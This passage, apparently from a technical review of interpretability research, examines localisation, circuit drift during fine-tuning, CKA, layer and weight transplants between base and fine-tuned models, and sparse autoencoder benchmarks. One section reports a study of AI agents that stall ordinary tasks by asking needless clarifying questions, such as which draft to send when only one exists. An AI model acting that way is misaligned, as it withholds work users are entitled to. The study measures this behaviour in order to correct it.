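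Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows where a model carries information about a fact during a run, which may not be where a change would best alter the output. The two places can differ because an edit at one layer can outweigh what other layers add to the residual stream. In their view, many layers could store a given fact, and some happen to.

They still see some value in tracing, because it drew attention to the last token of the subject's name, where ROME does work better on average. But they point out that this is also a comparison of averages, and that a fact-by-fact analysis would be stronger evidence. Their results cover short factual prompts in two fairly small models. Some later users of ROME have dropped the locating step. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests edits to moral judgements in GPT-2 XL, used a software library's default layer and did no tracing.

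### Successful edits at random heads

Researchers also treat a successful edit as evidence that they found the right location. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) examines a case where this evidence looked excellent. Earlier researchers trained a classifier on each of the 1,024 attention heads of Alpaca-7B to separate truthful from untruthful answers. They then shifted the activations of the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers in the truthful direction. This made the model's answers more truthful, while the same procedure at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect.

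However, the method computed the shift from the same activations it had used to select the heads, so a random head may have failed because its shift was badly estimated. Wang and Veitch therefore trained the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With these edits, random heads were often just as effective as the selected ones, and both did about as well as fine-tuning the output weights of every head. They also sampled 24 single heads at random and found five that could each do as well alone, although none of the five had an accurate classifier.

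The selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, so the classifiers may have detected something about the model's knowledge, but they did not identify an especially good place to control its output. An optimised edit can give a component a role it never had. Copying in the weights or activations that training produced is a fairer test of what the component contributed to a behaviour change.

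### Locating a skill before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can also change which components matter. Suppose a skill depends on components B1 and B2, but unrestricted training would move it to A1 and A2. A developer who locates the skill beforehand and freezes everything except B1 and B2 prevents training from reaching that better solution.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating by Old Maps*, followed circuits through fine-tuning in Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, using 15 datasets. In most runs the model had to learn a target task while keeping its performance on another, usually a set of science questions called OpenBookQA. The components were individual weight matrices inside attention heads and MLPs, and the connections between them were the circuit's edges. The effect I of an edge is the size of the change in the logits when the researchers patch it. They defined two scores from these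 effects:

Circuit Distance = sum over all edges of |I_after − I_before|

Circuit Stability = average of ρ(C₁, C₂)

Circuit Distance is supposed to show how far the circuit has moved, and Chen and colleagues also rescale it to make tasks comparable. For Circuit Stability, they draw two random samples, each a fifth of the dataset, and locate the circuit separately with each, which gives C₁ and C₂. ρ is the rank correlation between the edge effects of C₁ and C₂. A value near 1 means that the edges rank in nearly the same order in both, which they take as a sign that the model has settled on a mechanism.

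In Mistral-7B, attention circuits generally moved more than MLP circuits and were less stable:

| Task | Distance, attention (×10⁻⁵) | Distance, MLP (×10⁻⁵) | Stability, attention | Stability, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induction (continuing a repeated pattern) | 1.65 | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Reversing a list | 1.54 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.76 |
| FEVER (facts) | 1.15 | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| zsRE (facts) | 1.20 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 |

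One exception to this pattern is a task about choosing the right pronoun for a name, where the MLP part moved slightly more than the attention part (0.95 against 0.89). Circuits also moved when Chen and colleagues trained only on examples that the model already got right, so the movement isn't just a sign of learning something new.

They then fine-tuned Mistral-7B in three ways: training every component, training only the 800 components that circuit discovery had located, and training 800 random components with the same proportion from attention and MLPs. Training the located components gave better accuracy than training everything, but had no substantial advantage over training random ones. Restricting the training helped, perhaps because fewer parameters make optimisation easier.

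### Where locating did help

Earlier studies of unlearning, which aims to remove knowledge or an ability from a model, had reported large benefits from localisation. Chen and colleagues suspected the benefits were large because these studies mostly deal with facts, whose MLP-heavy circuits move less during training. They compared removing hazardous biological knowledge (the WMDP-Bio dataset) with removing the induction skill. They measured forgetting as 1 minus the accuracy on the material to be removed, and retention as the accuracy on OpenBookQA.

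| Trained components | Biology: forgetting | Biology: retention | Induction: forgetting | Induction: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.685 | 0.467 | 0.873 | 0.324 |
| Random | 0.716 | 0.441 | 0.952 | 0.359 |
| Located | 0.736 | 0.457 | 0.955 | 0.367 |

For biology, the located components beat the random ones by 2.0 points on forgetting and 1.6 on retention. For induction, the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 points. This fits their explanation, but the advantage for biology is modest, and two tasks are little evidence for a general rule.

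Chen and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the whole model on arithmetic first, locating the circuit in the finished model, and using that circuit to choose which components to train. This gave substantially better accuracy on both arithmetic and OpenBookQA, but it requires full fine-tuning before one can choose which components to fine-tune. Enlarging the original circuit helped as well, but the best results came at 3,000 to 3,500 components, nearly 80 percent of the total and therefore close to training everything.

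### Distance and stability as summary indices

Circuit Distance and Circuit Stability each compress thousands of edge effects into one number, so they warrant the same suspicion as circuit faithfulness scores. For example, three edges might have effects of 4, 2 and 1. If training doubles them to 8, 4 and 2, the distance is 4 + 2 + 1 = 7, even though the same edges matter in the same order. If training instead swaps the first and last effects, giving 1, 2 and 4, the distance is 3 + 0 + 3 = 6. Most people would say the circuit moved in the second case, yet its distance is lower. Dividing both distances by the same constant wouldn't change that.

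Part of the gap in Circuit Distance between attention and MLPs could come from attention having more edges. The metric is a sum over edges, and each layer has dozens of attention heads but only one MLP. The published formula does not average over edges, though the actual calculation may have. Comparing the same kind of component across tasks avoids this problem. Attention distance was higher for induction and list reversal than for the two factual tasks, which is better evidence that skills move more than facts.

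Measurement noise also affects Circuit Distance. Before any training, Circuit Stability was 0.78 for the biology task and 0.63 for induction, so two samples of data gave noticeably different circuits for the same network. Circuit Distance would therefore be above zero even if training changed nothing, and a sensible baseline would be the distance between circuits estimated from two samples before training. The score also varied with the method of circuit discovery. For the pronoun task, three methods gave distances of 3.27, 3.69 and 4.66. Some of that spread may reflect real differences between the trained networks, because the choice of method could also affect which components the researchers trained.

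This weakens the explanation for why located and random components did about equally well, which is that the circuits moved away during training. The finding itself is based on accuracy, so it is unaffected. The experiment with the later circuit supports the explanation without using either score, but it covers only arithmetic.

### Attempts to rescue localisation

One response to Hase and colleagues is that the answer depends on the task. *Localized Definitions and Distributed Reasoning* (2025), a proof-of-concept study using activation patching, found that factual recall was localised while associative reasoning was spread across the network. That may well be true, but Hase and colleagues studied factual recall, where localisation should have worked best.

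Another response is that whole layers are too coarse. *Precise Localization of Memories* (2025) selects individual neurons instead, and reports better edits than other locate-then-edit methods on most of its measures, though with somewhat less fluent text. Better averages are useful for editing facts, but they don't settle the dispute, because ROME also had excellent averages even though its tracing results were uninformative about individual facts.

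*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, 2026) provides a more direct test, using agents that ask needless questions. For example, an agent told to ship the draft addressed to Sam asks which draft the user means, even though there is only one. Four of the five model families suitable for the study asked needless questions on more than 80 percent of unambiguous requests.

The researchers first looked for a direction in the activations that separated asking from acting. When they shifted the activations along it at one depth, 72 to 100 percent of the needless questions in each of the five families turned into correct actions. Random directions changed at most one case in 74, which makes this a very clear localisation by the standards of this field.

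They then tried to make the fix permanent by training only the layers around that depth, and compared this with ordinary fine-tuning on the same corrections. For Qwen2.5-3B, the restricted training met every criterion they had set in advance, on three versions of the data. Ordinary fine-tuning failed all three times on retention, the requirement that the model keep asking for clarification when a request really is ambiguous. The result was reversed for three other families, and for Phi-4 it changed from one run to the next.

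Zavattari and colleagues had also written down a geometric rule to predict which families would benefit from restricted training. The rule failed on the first new family they tried. A revised rule also failed, and they had committed to stopping there. Until someone finds a rule that works, a developer who has located a behaviour this clearly will still have to train the model with and without the restriction to learn whether knowing the location helps.

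## Swapping layers and weights between a base model and its fine-tuned version

Researchers with both a base model and its fine-tuned version can compare them directly, without guessing in advance which components training will change. A quick way is to run both on the same prompts and measure how similar their activations are at each layer. The layer where the activations differ most may be driving the difference in the models' behavior. Researchers can test this by swapping parts between the two models.

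### Linear CKA

The usual similarity score is linear centred kernel alignment, or CKA, from *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Let X be a table of the base model's activations at one layer, with a row for each token and a column for each coordinate, and let Y be the same table for the descendant. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

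where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The score is high when tokens with similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other. It runs from 0 to 1, and *The System Prompt Illusion* (2026) explains that a score of 1 means the two sets of activations are identical apart from rotation, reflection and a uniform change of scale. This tolerance is useful for networks trained separately, whose coordinates don't correspond. A descendant inherits its coordinates from the base model, so here the tolerance mostly throws information away.

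Ciaperoni, Di Vece and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used CKA to compare a small 24-layer Qwen model with its fine-tuned version. After fine-tuning on bad medical advice, the model recommended urgent care in 10.8 percent of urgent scenarios, down from 29.0 percent. The two versions had similar activations in the early layers and differed most at layer 22. The researchers repeated the comparison with paraphrased prompts and with three fine-tuned models trained from different random seeds. The results correlated at r = 0.99 in both checks.

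Ciaperoni and colleagues still call this evidence correlational. CKA compares activations without changing them, so it can't show how changing layer 22 would affect the advice. The r of 0.99 means that the measurement is repeatable, but it would also be repeatable if layer 22 differed most only because small changes from all the earlier layers had accumulated there.

They therefore tested layer 22 by replacing its output activations with the base model's at each step of the fine-tuned model's answer. This patching raised the rate of urgent-care recommendations to 22.6 percent, recovering nearly two-thirds of the drop, although the 95 percent confidence interval for the rise was wide (2.2 to 20.4 percentage points). Patching layer 3 instead gave a rate of 7.5 percent. The size of the recovery also depended on the score used. A language model that rated the answers for safety from 1 to 5 gave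 the base model 3.57, the fine-tuned model 1.97 and the patched model 3.73, which looks like a complete recovery.

Ciaperoni and colleagues conclude that layer 22 is causally involved. But the activations leaving layer 22 contain everything the first 22 layers added to the residual stream, so the patch replaces the contributions of all but the last two layers. The experiment shows that much of the change is present in the stream by that point. Any earlier layer could have added it, and the test at layer 3 does little to rule out layers 4 to 21.

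In three larger models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, linear CKA was lowest at the last layer, which is unhelpful because patching that layer trivially reproduces the base model's output. A few coordinates with very large values dominated the score, so the researchers standardised every coordinate. The lowest score was then at layer 13 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen3-4B it was at layer 15, but patching there produced some degenerate text, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B it was still at the last layer, so they used the third-to-last to match the small model. Patching moved the answers towards the base model's in all three, even in Qwen2.5-14B, where CKA had not selected the layer. A successful patch is therefore weak evidence that CKA had found the right place. The work on truthfulness had a similar problem, because edits at random attention heads also succeeded.

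### When CKA and function diverge

Very large coordinates are common in some models. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found activations of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, while in Llama-3-8B the largest were only 30 to 40. A small example shows what this can do to CKA. Suppose a layer has two uncorrelated coordinates, one with a variance of 100 and the other with a variance of 1. Fine-tuning leaves the first as it was and replaces the second with unrelated values of the same variance. Then

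CKA = 100² / (100² + 1²) = 0.9999

even if the behaviour depends entirely on the second coordinate. Rotating all the activations would leave CKA at exactly 1, but later layers look for information in particular directions and would no longer find it there.

CKA can also change when a network's function does not. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes an experiment that took two identical sets of activations and moved one data point in one set. CKA fell almost to zero, although the classes were as easy to separate as before. The same researchers could also set the CKA between layers to values chosen in advance, with almost no effect on what the network did. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) compared 14 language models on 800 problems and describes the opposite mismatch. According to its subtitle, the models "agree on representations but disagree on reasoning".

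CKA carries some information about function. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) tested whether similarity measures track differences in what networks can do, such as differences in the accuracy of a classifier trained on a layer's activations. CKA did better on language tasks than PWCCA, an older measure. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) points out that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so it is hard to tell whether 0.9 is high or low. Stitching avoids this problem by joining the early part of one network to the late part of another and measuring how well the hybrid works.

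### The four-cell test

A base model and its descendant can usually be joined without any adapter, because they have the same architecture and coordinates. Zhou (2026), in *Same Targets, Different Computation*, used this to find out whether what the late layers learned still works on the base model's early computation. Cut both models at the same layer. Let U_B and U_D be the activations that reach the cut in the base model and the descendant, and let L_B and L_D be the layers after it. For a pair of tokens t⁺ and t⁻, the measure is

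Y(U, L) = logit of t⁺ − logit of t⁻

There are four combinations of early state and late layers. Two differences give the effect of installing the descendant's late layers, and a third compares them:

Δ_B = Y(U_B, L_D) − Y(U_B, L_B)

Δ_D = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B)

C = Δ_D − Δ_B

Zhou runs both models on the same prompt until their top-ranked next tokens first differ. At that point, t⁺ is the fine-tuned model's token and t⁻ is the base model's. Zhou splits each model at about 60 percent of its depth and uses the same output layer for all four combinations of early and late layers, so that differences between the models' output layers can't affect the comparison.

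The results below come from OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B fine-tuned for mathematics, and from five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

| | Δ_B (after base state) | Δ_D (after own state) | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OpenMath2, math prompts** | +3.430 | +3.275 | −0.154 |
| **Mean of five instruction-tuned pairs** | +0.759 | +2.439 | +1.680 |

OpenMath2's late layers work about as well on the base model's early state as on OpenMath2's own, and the interval for its interaction includes zero. In the instruction-tuned models, only 31 percent of the late layers' effect remains when they receive the base model's state. The interaction was positive in all five of these pairs, from +1.253 for Llama to +2.534 for Mistral, with a 95 percent interval of 1.603 to 1.757 for the mean. Swapping late layers only inside the fine-tuned model would show a large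 effect in both cases, 3.275 for OpenMath2 and 2.439 for the instruction-tuned models, but would not reveal that most of the second effect depends on the fine-tuned model's own early state.

C is the same interaction as the 4 points in the earlier two-part example. Writing it out gives

C = Y(U_D, L_D) − Y(U_D, L_B) − Y(U_B, L_D) + Y(U_B, L_B)

which stays the same if early and late trade places. Zhou calls it upstream dependence, but it is equally the amount by which the early changes work better with the descendant's late layers. The number alone can't establish which half relies on the other.

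The patching results of Ciaperoni and colleagues happen to cover all four combinations of early state and late layers, with the cut after layer 22. With the base model's early state, swapping in the fine-tuned model's last two layers lowers the rate of urgent-care recommendations from 29.0 to 22.6 percent. With the fine-tuned model's early state, the rate is 10.8 percent with either model's last two layers. The late layers therefore appear to have a small effect of their own, which disappears once the early changes are present. That effect is a difference of only six of 93 scenarios, so it may be noise.

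### How the interaction depends on the prompts

Zhou also measured seven models derived from Llama-3.1-8B on the same 1,400 prompts, which covered factual questions, reasoning, conversation and other tasks. Three of the seven are versions of Tulu, because its developers released models from successive stages of training.

| Descendant | C (logits) |
|---|---|
| OpenMath2 | −0.535 |
| Tulu, supervised fine-tuning | +0.458 |
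| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | +1.391 |
| Meta Instruct | +1.570 |
| Hermes-3 | +1.646 |
| Tulu, after preference training | +1.732 |
| Tulu, final | +2.202 |

OpenMath2's interaction is near zero on math prompts but clearly negative on the general prompts used here, with an interval from −0.670 to −0.413. A model that Zhou trained further on biomedical text scored +0.018 on the general prompts and +0.283 on biomedical ones. The score therefore depends on both the model and the prompts, and a value near zero on general prompts doesn't rule out an interaction in the domain that training targeted.

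The interaction also depends on where the researcher cuts the model and which tokens they score. In the five instruction-tuned pairs, the mean interaction was +1.795 with the cut at half depth and +0.340 with only the last block swapped, though it was positive in every pair at every cut. At disagreements chosen at random from later in the text, the interaction was 56 percent as large as at the first disagreement. The first disagreement therefore overstates the average, although it is a natural place to look because the models have written identical text up to that point.

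A positive interaction could also arise because crossing the models disrupts the hybrids. Suppose the base model's logit for its own token is 1 higher than for the descendant's token, the descendant favors its own token by 3, and both hybrids are so disrupted that they score the two tokens equally. The four values of Y are then −1, 0, 0 and 3, so Δ_B is 1, Δ_D is 3 and C is 2, only because the descendant's margin is larger. Zhou's controls make disruption unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could still explain some of it. Correcting for any rotation between the two models' activations changed the mean interaction only from +1.609 to +1.615, and a control that scrambled the difference without changing its magnitude produced 0.31 times the original effect.

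### Changing only the cue

The released models differ in data, training method and much else, so their scores can't show what makes a descendant's late layers depend on its early ones. Zhou therefore trained pairs of models that differed in one respect, using LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them. The models learned to answer short problems in four formats: as plain text, as JSON, as XML or with the answer reversed. The prompt asked for the format in ordinary words in the familiar version and contained an invented code such as "DAX" in the novel version. Both versions used the same problems, target responses and number of training steps.

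| Base model | Measure | Seed 60 | Seed 61 | Seed 62 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | C, ordinary words | +0.825 | +0.370 | +1.577 |
| | C, invented code | +3.877 | +9.874 | +5.712 |
| | Difference | +3.053 | +9.504 | +4.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | C, ordinary words | −4.547 | −6.220 | −3.817 |
| | C, invented code | −2.453 | −2.499 | +2.910 |
| | Difference | +2.094 | +3.721 | +6.727 |

The average increase was 5.56 logits for Qwen (95 percent interval 3.07 to 9.47) and 4.18 for Llama (2.11 to 6.70). Whole-model comparisons would not have shown this increase, because both versions used the requested format at least 99.8 percent of the time, got similar shares of the answers right and had weight changes of closely matched size.

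Zhou suggests that the base model's early layers already encode a request for JSON in a form that the fine-tuned late layers can use. The base model never learned what "DAX" means, so its early layers can't indicate which format to use. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't identify the components involved.

All six differences are positive, which is good evidence about the direction of the effect. Its size is much less certain because each interval comes from resampling only three seeds and runs almost exactly from the lowest seed to the highest. In Llama, five of the six interactions are negative, so the new late layers had a larger effect when they followed the base model's state than when they followed their own. For two of the three seeds, the invented code made the interaction less negative but not positive.

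The choice of the comparison token, t⁻, also matters. Zhou originally chose it separately for each version, and the two choices agreed in only 2 of 468 test cases. Before pooling the results, Zhou switched to a shared comparison token and rescored the one run that had used the old rule. Measured by the logit of the right answer alone, the increase is 4.13 for Llama but 2.15 for Qwen, with an interval from 0.06 to 5.05. More than half of the Qwen result therefore came from changes in the comparison token's logit. The experiment covers two base models and one simple task, so it is too early to say how often new cues have this effect.

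### Hybrids with effects of their own

Other studies have patched activations between a base model and its fine-tuned version at particular positions in the input. In *Represented but misread* (2026), a base version of the model OLMo 2 scored −0.12 on the paper's measure and a fine-tuned version scored −0.50. Patching activations at the positions of the text being read transferred none of this difference at any layer, but patching them at the positions after the text did transfer it. At layer 14, the base model scored −0.59 with the fine-tuned model's activations, and the fine-tuned model scored −0.02 with the base model's.

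Both patches transferred more than the entire difference. The overshoot was much larger in another comparison, where the patched base model scored −0.48 although the fine-tuned model scored only −0.04. The study concludes that hybrids "produce effects of their own". A restored share above 100 percent suggests that the hybrid is doing something neither model does, and such effects could also inflate shares below 100 percent.

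One remedy is to measure the disruption separately. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied how models carry digits in written arithmetic, using two checkpoints from successive stages of training. The researchers patched activations from one checkpoint into another, taken from a matched problem that differed in whether a 1 was carried. They then subtracted the result of a control patch, which also came from the other checkpoint but from the same problem:

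carry effect = m(opposite carry) − m(same problem)

where m is the receiving model's preference for the digit that the opposite carry would require. The control crosses the models without changing the carry, so the subtraction should remove damage that comes only from crossing. Across the four combinations of source and receiver, the results did not support a simple account in which each checkpoint's later layers work best with its own early state. With only 15 pairs of problems, however, the test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

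### Transplanting weights

Patching activations has another drawback for finding the source of a change. An attention head's activations depend on everything before it, so copying them from the fine-tuned model also copies the effects of all the changes earlier in the network. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead copy weights into the base model. A transplanted head receives its inputs from the base model, and the patched network differs from the base model only in that head's weights.

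They used this method to study how Llama models with 3 to 13 billion parameters learned to follow instructions such as writing only in capital letters. For each instruction, the procedure is as follows:

1. Run the fine-tuned model with and without the instruction, and average the difference in its activations at each layer. This gives a direction for every layer.
2. Add each direction to the base model's activations, and choose the layer where this best restores the fine-tuned model's behaviour. Call that layer's direction v.
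3. Measure F, the similarity between a model's activations at that layer and v.
4. Copy one component's weights from the fine-tuned model into the base model, and measure F again.

A component's score is the share of the difference that the transplant restores, averaged over prompts:

score = average of [F(base with transplant) − F(base)] / [F(fine-tuned) − F(base)]

If F is 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in the fine-tuned model and 0.3 after the transplant, the score is 0.25. Each component is a single attention head or MLP neuron. For a neuron, the transplant includes its incoming and outgoing weights. For a head, it includes only the query and output weights, because heads often share key and value weights. The score therefore doesn't count any changes that training made to the shared weights.

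The score is only as good as the internal target it measures. Adding v to the base model brought back some of the instruction-following, which supports this choice of target. But Sun and colleagues obtained reliable enough directions for only six of the tasks in IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. The results may not apply to instructions whose effect no single direction captures.

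### A layered account of instruction following

Weight patching and activation patching selected mostly different components. On the capital-letters task, activation patching favoured heads in the middle layers, while weight patching favoured neurons in the early layers. Ablating a few of the top heads sharply reduced performance, but restoring them in the base model recovered little of it. Restoring the early neurons recovered much more, and ablating them did more damage.

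Sun and colleagues infer three stages, in which early neurons create signals that represent the instruction, middle-layer heads collect and route those signals, and later neurons turn the result into output. The important heads attended more to the instruction than the same heads did in the base model, which is consistent with a routing role. The stages were similar across the six tasks, though the particular neurons differed. Restoring 2,000 neurons selected for one task usually helped that task most.

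They also traced backwards from the 20 heads that activation patching ranked highest, to find the neurons that feed into them. On average, weight patching had also selected 34 to 37 percent of these neurons, depending on the model. For the best-matching head, the average was 54 to 57 percent. This overlap supports the account, but the two selections aren't independent, because the tracing relies on the same weight changes and on similar gradients.

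Some of the apparent concentration in early neurons could also come from testing each component without the others. An early neuron receives almost the same input in both models, so transplanting it alone loses little. A later component may depend on changes that fine-tuning made to earlier components. In Zhou's instruction-tuned pairs, the late layers had an effect of 2.439 given their own model's early state but only 0.759 given the base model's, and a transplant into the base model measures only the smaller effect. Components after the chosen layer can't affect F at all, so Sun and colleagues scored those by how far they moved the base model's output towards the fine-tuned model's.

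### The quick approximation

Transplanting every neuron separately took 25 hours in the 3-billion-parameter model and 20 days in the 13-billion one. Sun and colleagues therefore also tried a first-order approximation, which multiplies each weight's change by the sensitivity of F to that weight in the base model:

change in F ≈ sum over the component's weights of (fine-tuned weight − base weight) × ∂F/∂weight

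This took 5 to 28 seconds. The table gives the overlap between the components this method ranked highest and those that exact transplants ranked highest.

| Model | Top 20 heads | Top 1,000 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.0% | 80.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-2-13B | 66.0% | 49.0% |

These models have hundreds of thousands of neurons, so two random sets of 1,000 would overlap by less than 1 percent. The approximation is useful for making a shortlist, but in the largest model it missed half of the neurons that mattered most, and the overlap shrank as the models grew. Sun and colleagues recommend confirming the shortlisted neurons with exact transplants, which removes false candidates but can't recover neurons the approximation missed.

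### Merging models

If the scores identify where a skill is located, they should help merge several fine-tuned models into one. Sun and colleagues merged models specialised in instructions, mathematics and code by giving each model more influence over the components where it scored higher. They compared this method with six others by average score on six benchmarks. The last two columns leave out one of these benchmarks, IFEval.

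| Merged models | Sun and colleagues | Best other method | Sun and colleagues, without IFEval | Best other method, without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code and instructions | 37.75 | 34.53 | 34.51 | 34.78 |
| Instructions and mathematics | 37.65 | 36.74 | 37.61 | 37.92 |
| Code and mathematics | 33.16 | 33.74 | 34.92 | 35.74 |
| All three | 37.79 | 36.99 | 36.91 | 38.10 |

The method had the best average across all six benchmarks for three of the four combinations, but for none when IFEval was left out. Its gain on IFEval was large (53.97 for code and instructions, compared with 40.30 for plain averaging), so it seems to be good at preserving instruction-following. However, Sun and colleagues developed the method on that same skill, and averaging all six benchmarks makes the gain look like a general improvement.

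The comparison also lacks a control that shuffles the same scores among the components. When researchers fine-tuned only the components that a localization method had picked out, randomly chosen components did about as well. A merge using shuffled scores would show whether something similar happens here.

### What single transplants miss

The early neurons in Sun and colleagues' experiments had a collective effect. Removing a fairly small group of them could make performance collapse abruptly, although no single neuron accounted for the behaviour. Suppose, for example, that four neurons changed in training and the model follows an instruction if at least two of them have their new weights:

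| Neurons with new weights | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Follows the instruction** | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Installing any one of the four neurons in the base model has no effect because one isn't enough. Reverting any one of them in the fine-tuned model has no effect because the other three suffice. Both experiments therefore wrongly suggest that none of the four neurons matters. In the earlier two-part example, the two experiments gave different results, which at least signalled that something was wrong.

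A continuous target such as F makes this less likely. One new neuron may bring the activations slightly closer to v even if the output doesn't change, and transplanting neurons one at a time would detect that. This may be why Sun and colleagues could find these neurons. A continuous target wouldn't help if the neurons' effects on F also depended on each other, for instance if one neuron responded only to a signal that another had learned to produce.

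Transplanting components in groups can detect those that matter only in combination. Sun and colleagues copied the top 5 percent of components into the base model together and recovered a substantial part of the instruction-following, more than they did with the same share selected by activation patching. However, they chose the group by scoring each component individually, so it might have left out components that matter only alongside others.

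Zhou's test, at the other extreme, moves an entire block of layers at once. It can't identify individual neurons, but it includes every interaction within the block and measures the interaction between the block and the layers before it. According to Zhou, a researcher who has already swapped the late layers in the fine-tuned model needs only one more forward pass to check whether the effect persists on the base model's early state.

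## Quality scores for sparse autoencoders

Unlike layers and attention heads, the latents of a sparse autoencoder (SAE) don't exist until someone trains the SAE. A researcher who wants to know whether a latent causes a change in behaviour therefore has to trust the SAE first. Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check the SAE against, so researchers rely on indirect scores. *SAEBench* (2025) collected the common ones in one suite. Chanin (2026), who helped build the suite, calls it the de facto standard in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and audits six of its tests.

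### What the scores measure

The most basic score is explained variance,

explained variance = 1 − (average of ‖x − x̂‖²) / (average of ‖x − x̄‖²)

where x̂ is again the SAE's reconstruction of the activations x, and x̄ is their average. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always outputting the average scores 0. Researchers usually report it along with L0, the average number of latents active at once. More active latents make reconstruction easier, so a fair comparison needs SAEs with similar L0.

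To compute the automated interpretability score, one language model reads passages that strongly activate a latent and writes a short description, such as "math expressions". A second model uses only this description to predict which other passages activate the latent. The score is the share of correct predictions, averaged over a sample of latents.

Sparse probing tests whether a few latents are enough to recognise a concept, such as French text or a doctor's biography. Researchers pick the k latents that best separate examples with and without the concept, train a simple classifier on those alone and report its accuracy. The original test uses five datasets. A later variant, sae-probes, uses 113 and tunes each classifier by cross-validation, which compares settings on data held out from training.

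RAVEL tests whether editing latents can change one attribute of an entity without changing its others. For example, researchers copy selected latents from the activations for "Tokyo" into those for "Paris". If the edit works, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language spoken there. The cause score measures whether the intended attribute changed, the isolation score measures whether the others stayed the same, and the main RAVEL score is the average of the two.

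Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a deliberately biased classifier, for example one that learned to recognise doctors from data in which all the doctors were men. Researchers ablate the N latents most associated with gender and test the classifier on balanced data:

SCR = (accuracy after ablation − biased accuracy) / (unbiased accuracy − biased accuracy)

Suppose ablation raises a classifier's accuracy from 0.60 to 0.72, and an unbiased classifier trained on balanced data reaches 0.90. The score is 0.4, because ablation closes 0.12 of the 0.30 gap.

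Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of four professions and ablates the N latents that matter most to one of them:

TPP = drop in accuracy for that profession − average drop for the other three

A drop of 20 points for nurses and 5 for the others would give 0.15. The standard N for both scores is 10.

### SAEs on untrained networks

If these scores reflect what a network learned, they should be lower for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on each model and on randomised versions of it. One version was the model before any training. In others, they replaced the trained weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance, either including the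 embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) or leaving them as trained. They also ran a control in which each token got a new random vector every time it occurred.

In many settings, the interpretability scores for the randomised networks were close to those for the trained ones, though less so in the smallest models. The control scored near chance. Training the SAEs on ten times as much text gave similar results. The score was also a poor measure of the SAE's own quality. In the 1-billion-parameter model, an SAE with a far smaller dictionary and 4 active latents instead of 32 was clearly worse at reconstruction but had a similar interpretability score.

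Latents that respond to a single word explain much of this. One latent in the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model was active on "trainers", whether the passage was about tennis coaches, medical simulators or running shoes. Such a latent is easy to describe, and finding it requires no understanding on the network's part. Heap and colleagues therefore also measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

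H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

where p₁ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on the first token, and so on. A latent active on only one token has H = 0. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, while in the randomised ones it tended to stay low. Entropy alone wouldn't make a good quality score, since the noise control had high entropy too. But only the trained network had latents that were both spread over many tokens and easy to describe.

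One could object that a random network is an unfair comparison, because it still preserves the structure of the text. Heap and colleagues take this seriously. If the input is a sparse sum of features, x = Dz, then multiplying it by any weight matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

which is the same sparse z with new directions. An SAE that finds word features in a random network may be describing it correctly. That is a good defence of SAEs, but it doesn't rescue the score. Someone looking for the effects of training needs to exclude latents that would exist without any training, and a high interpretability score can't do that.

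The result also may not hold for all models. Heap and colleagues tested one family of models. They cite earlier work in which interpretability scores did separate trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and another study in which SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones.

### Recovering 3,200 known features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on synthetic data so that the true features were known. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each artificial activation from about 20 of them. To match the data, they trained SAEs with 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active ones. They scored each feature's recovery as its highest cosine similarity with any dictionary vector, where 1 means the same direction.

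The experiments covered four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps the k strongest latents for each input. BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch, so the number of latents kept can vary between inputs. JumpReLU activates a latent only above a learned threshold. Matryoshka trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of them. The other three designs explained about 67 percent of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. For BatchTopK, only 3 of the 3,200 features had a similarity above 0.8. When some features were much more common than others, as seems to be the case in real models, all four designs explained about 71 percent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 percent of the features and the others recovered 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of them among the most common.

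This mismatch arises partly because some features occur much more often than others. In the distribution Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 9 percent of features account for about 59 percent of all feature activations. An SAE that learns only those can reconstruct much of its input while missing over 90 percent of the features.

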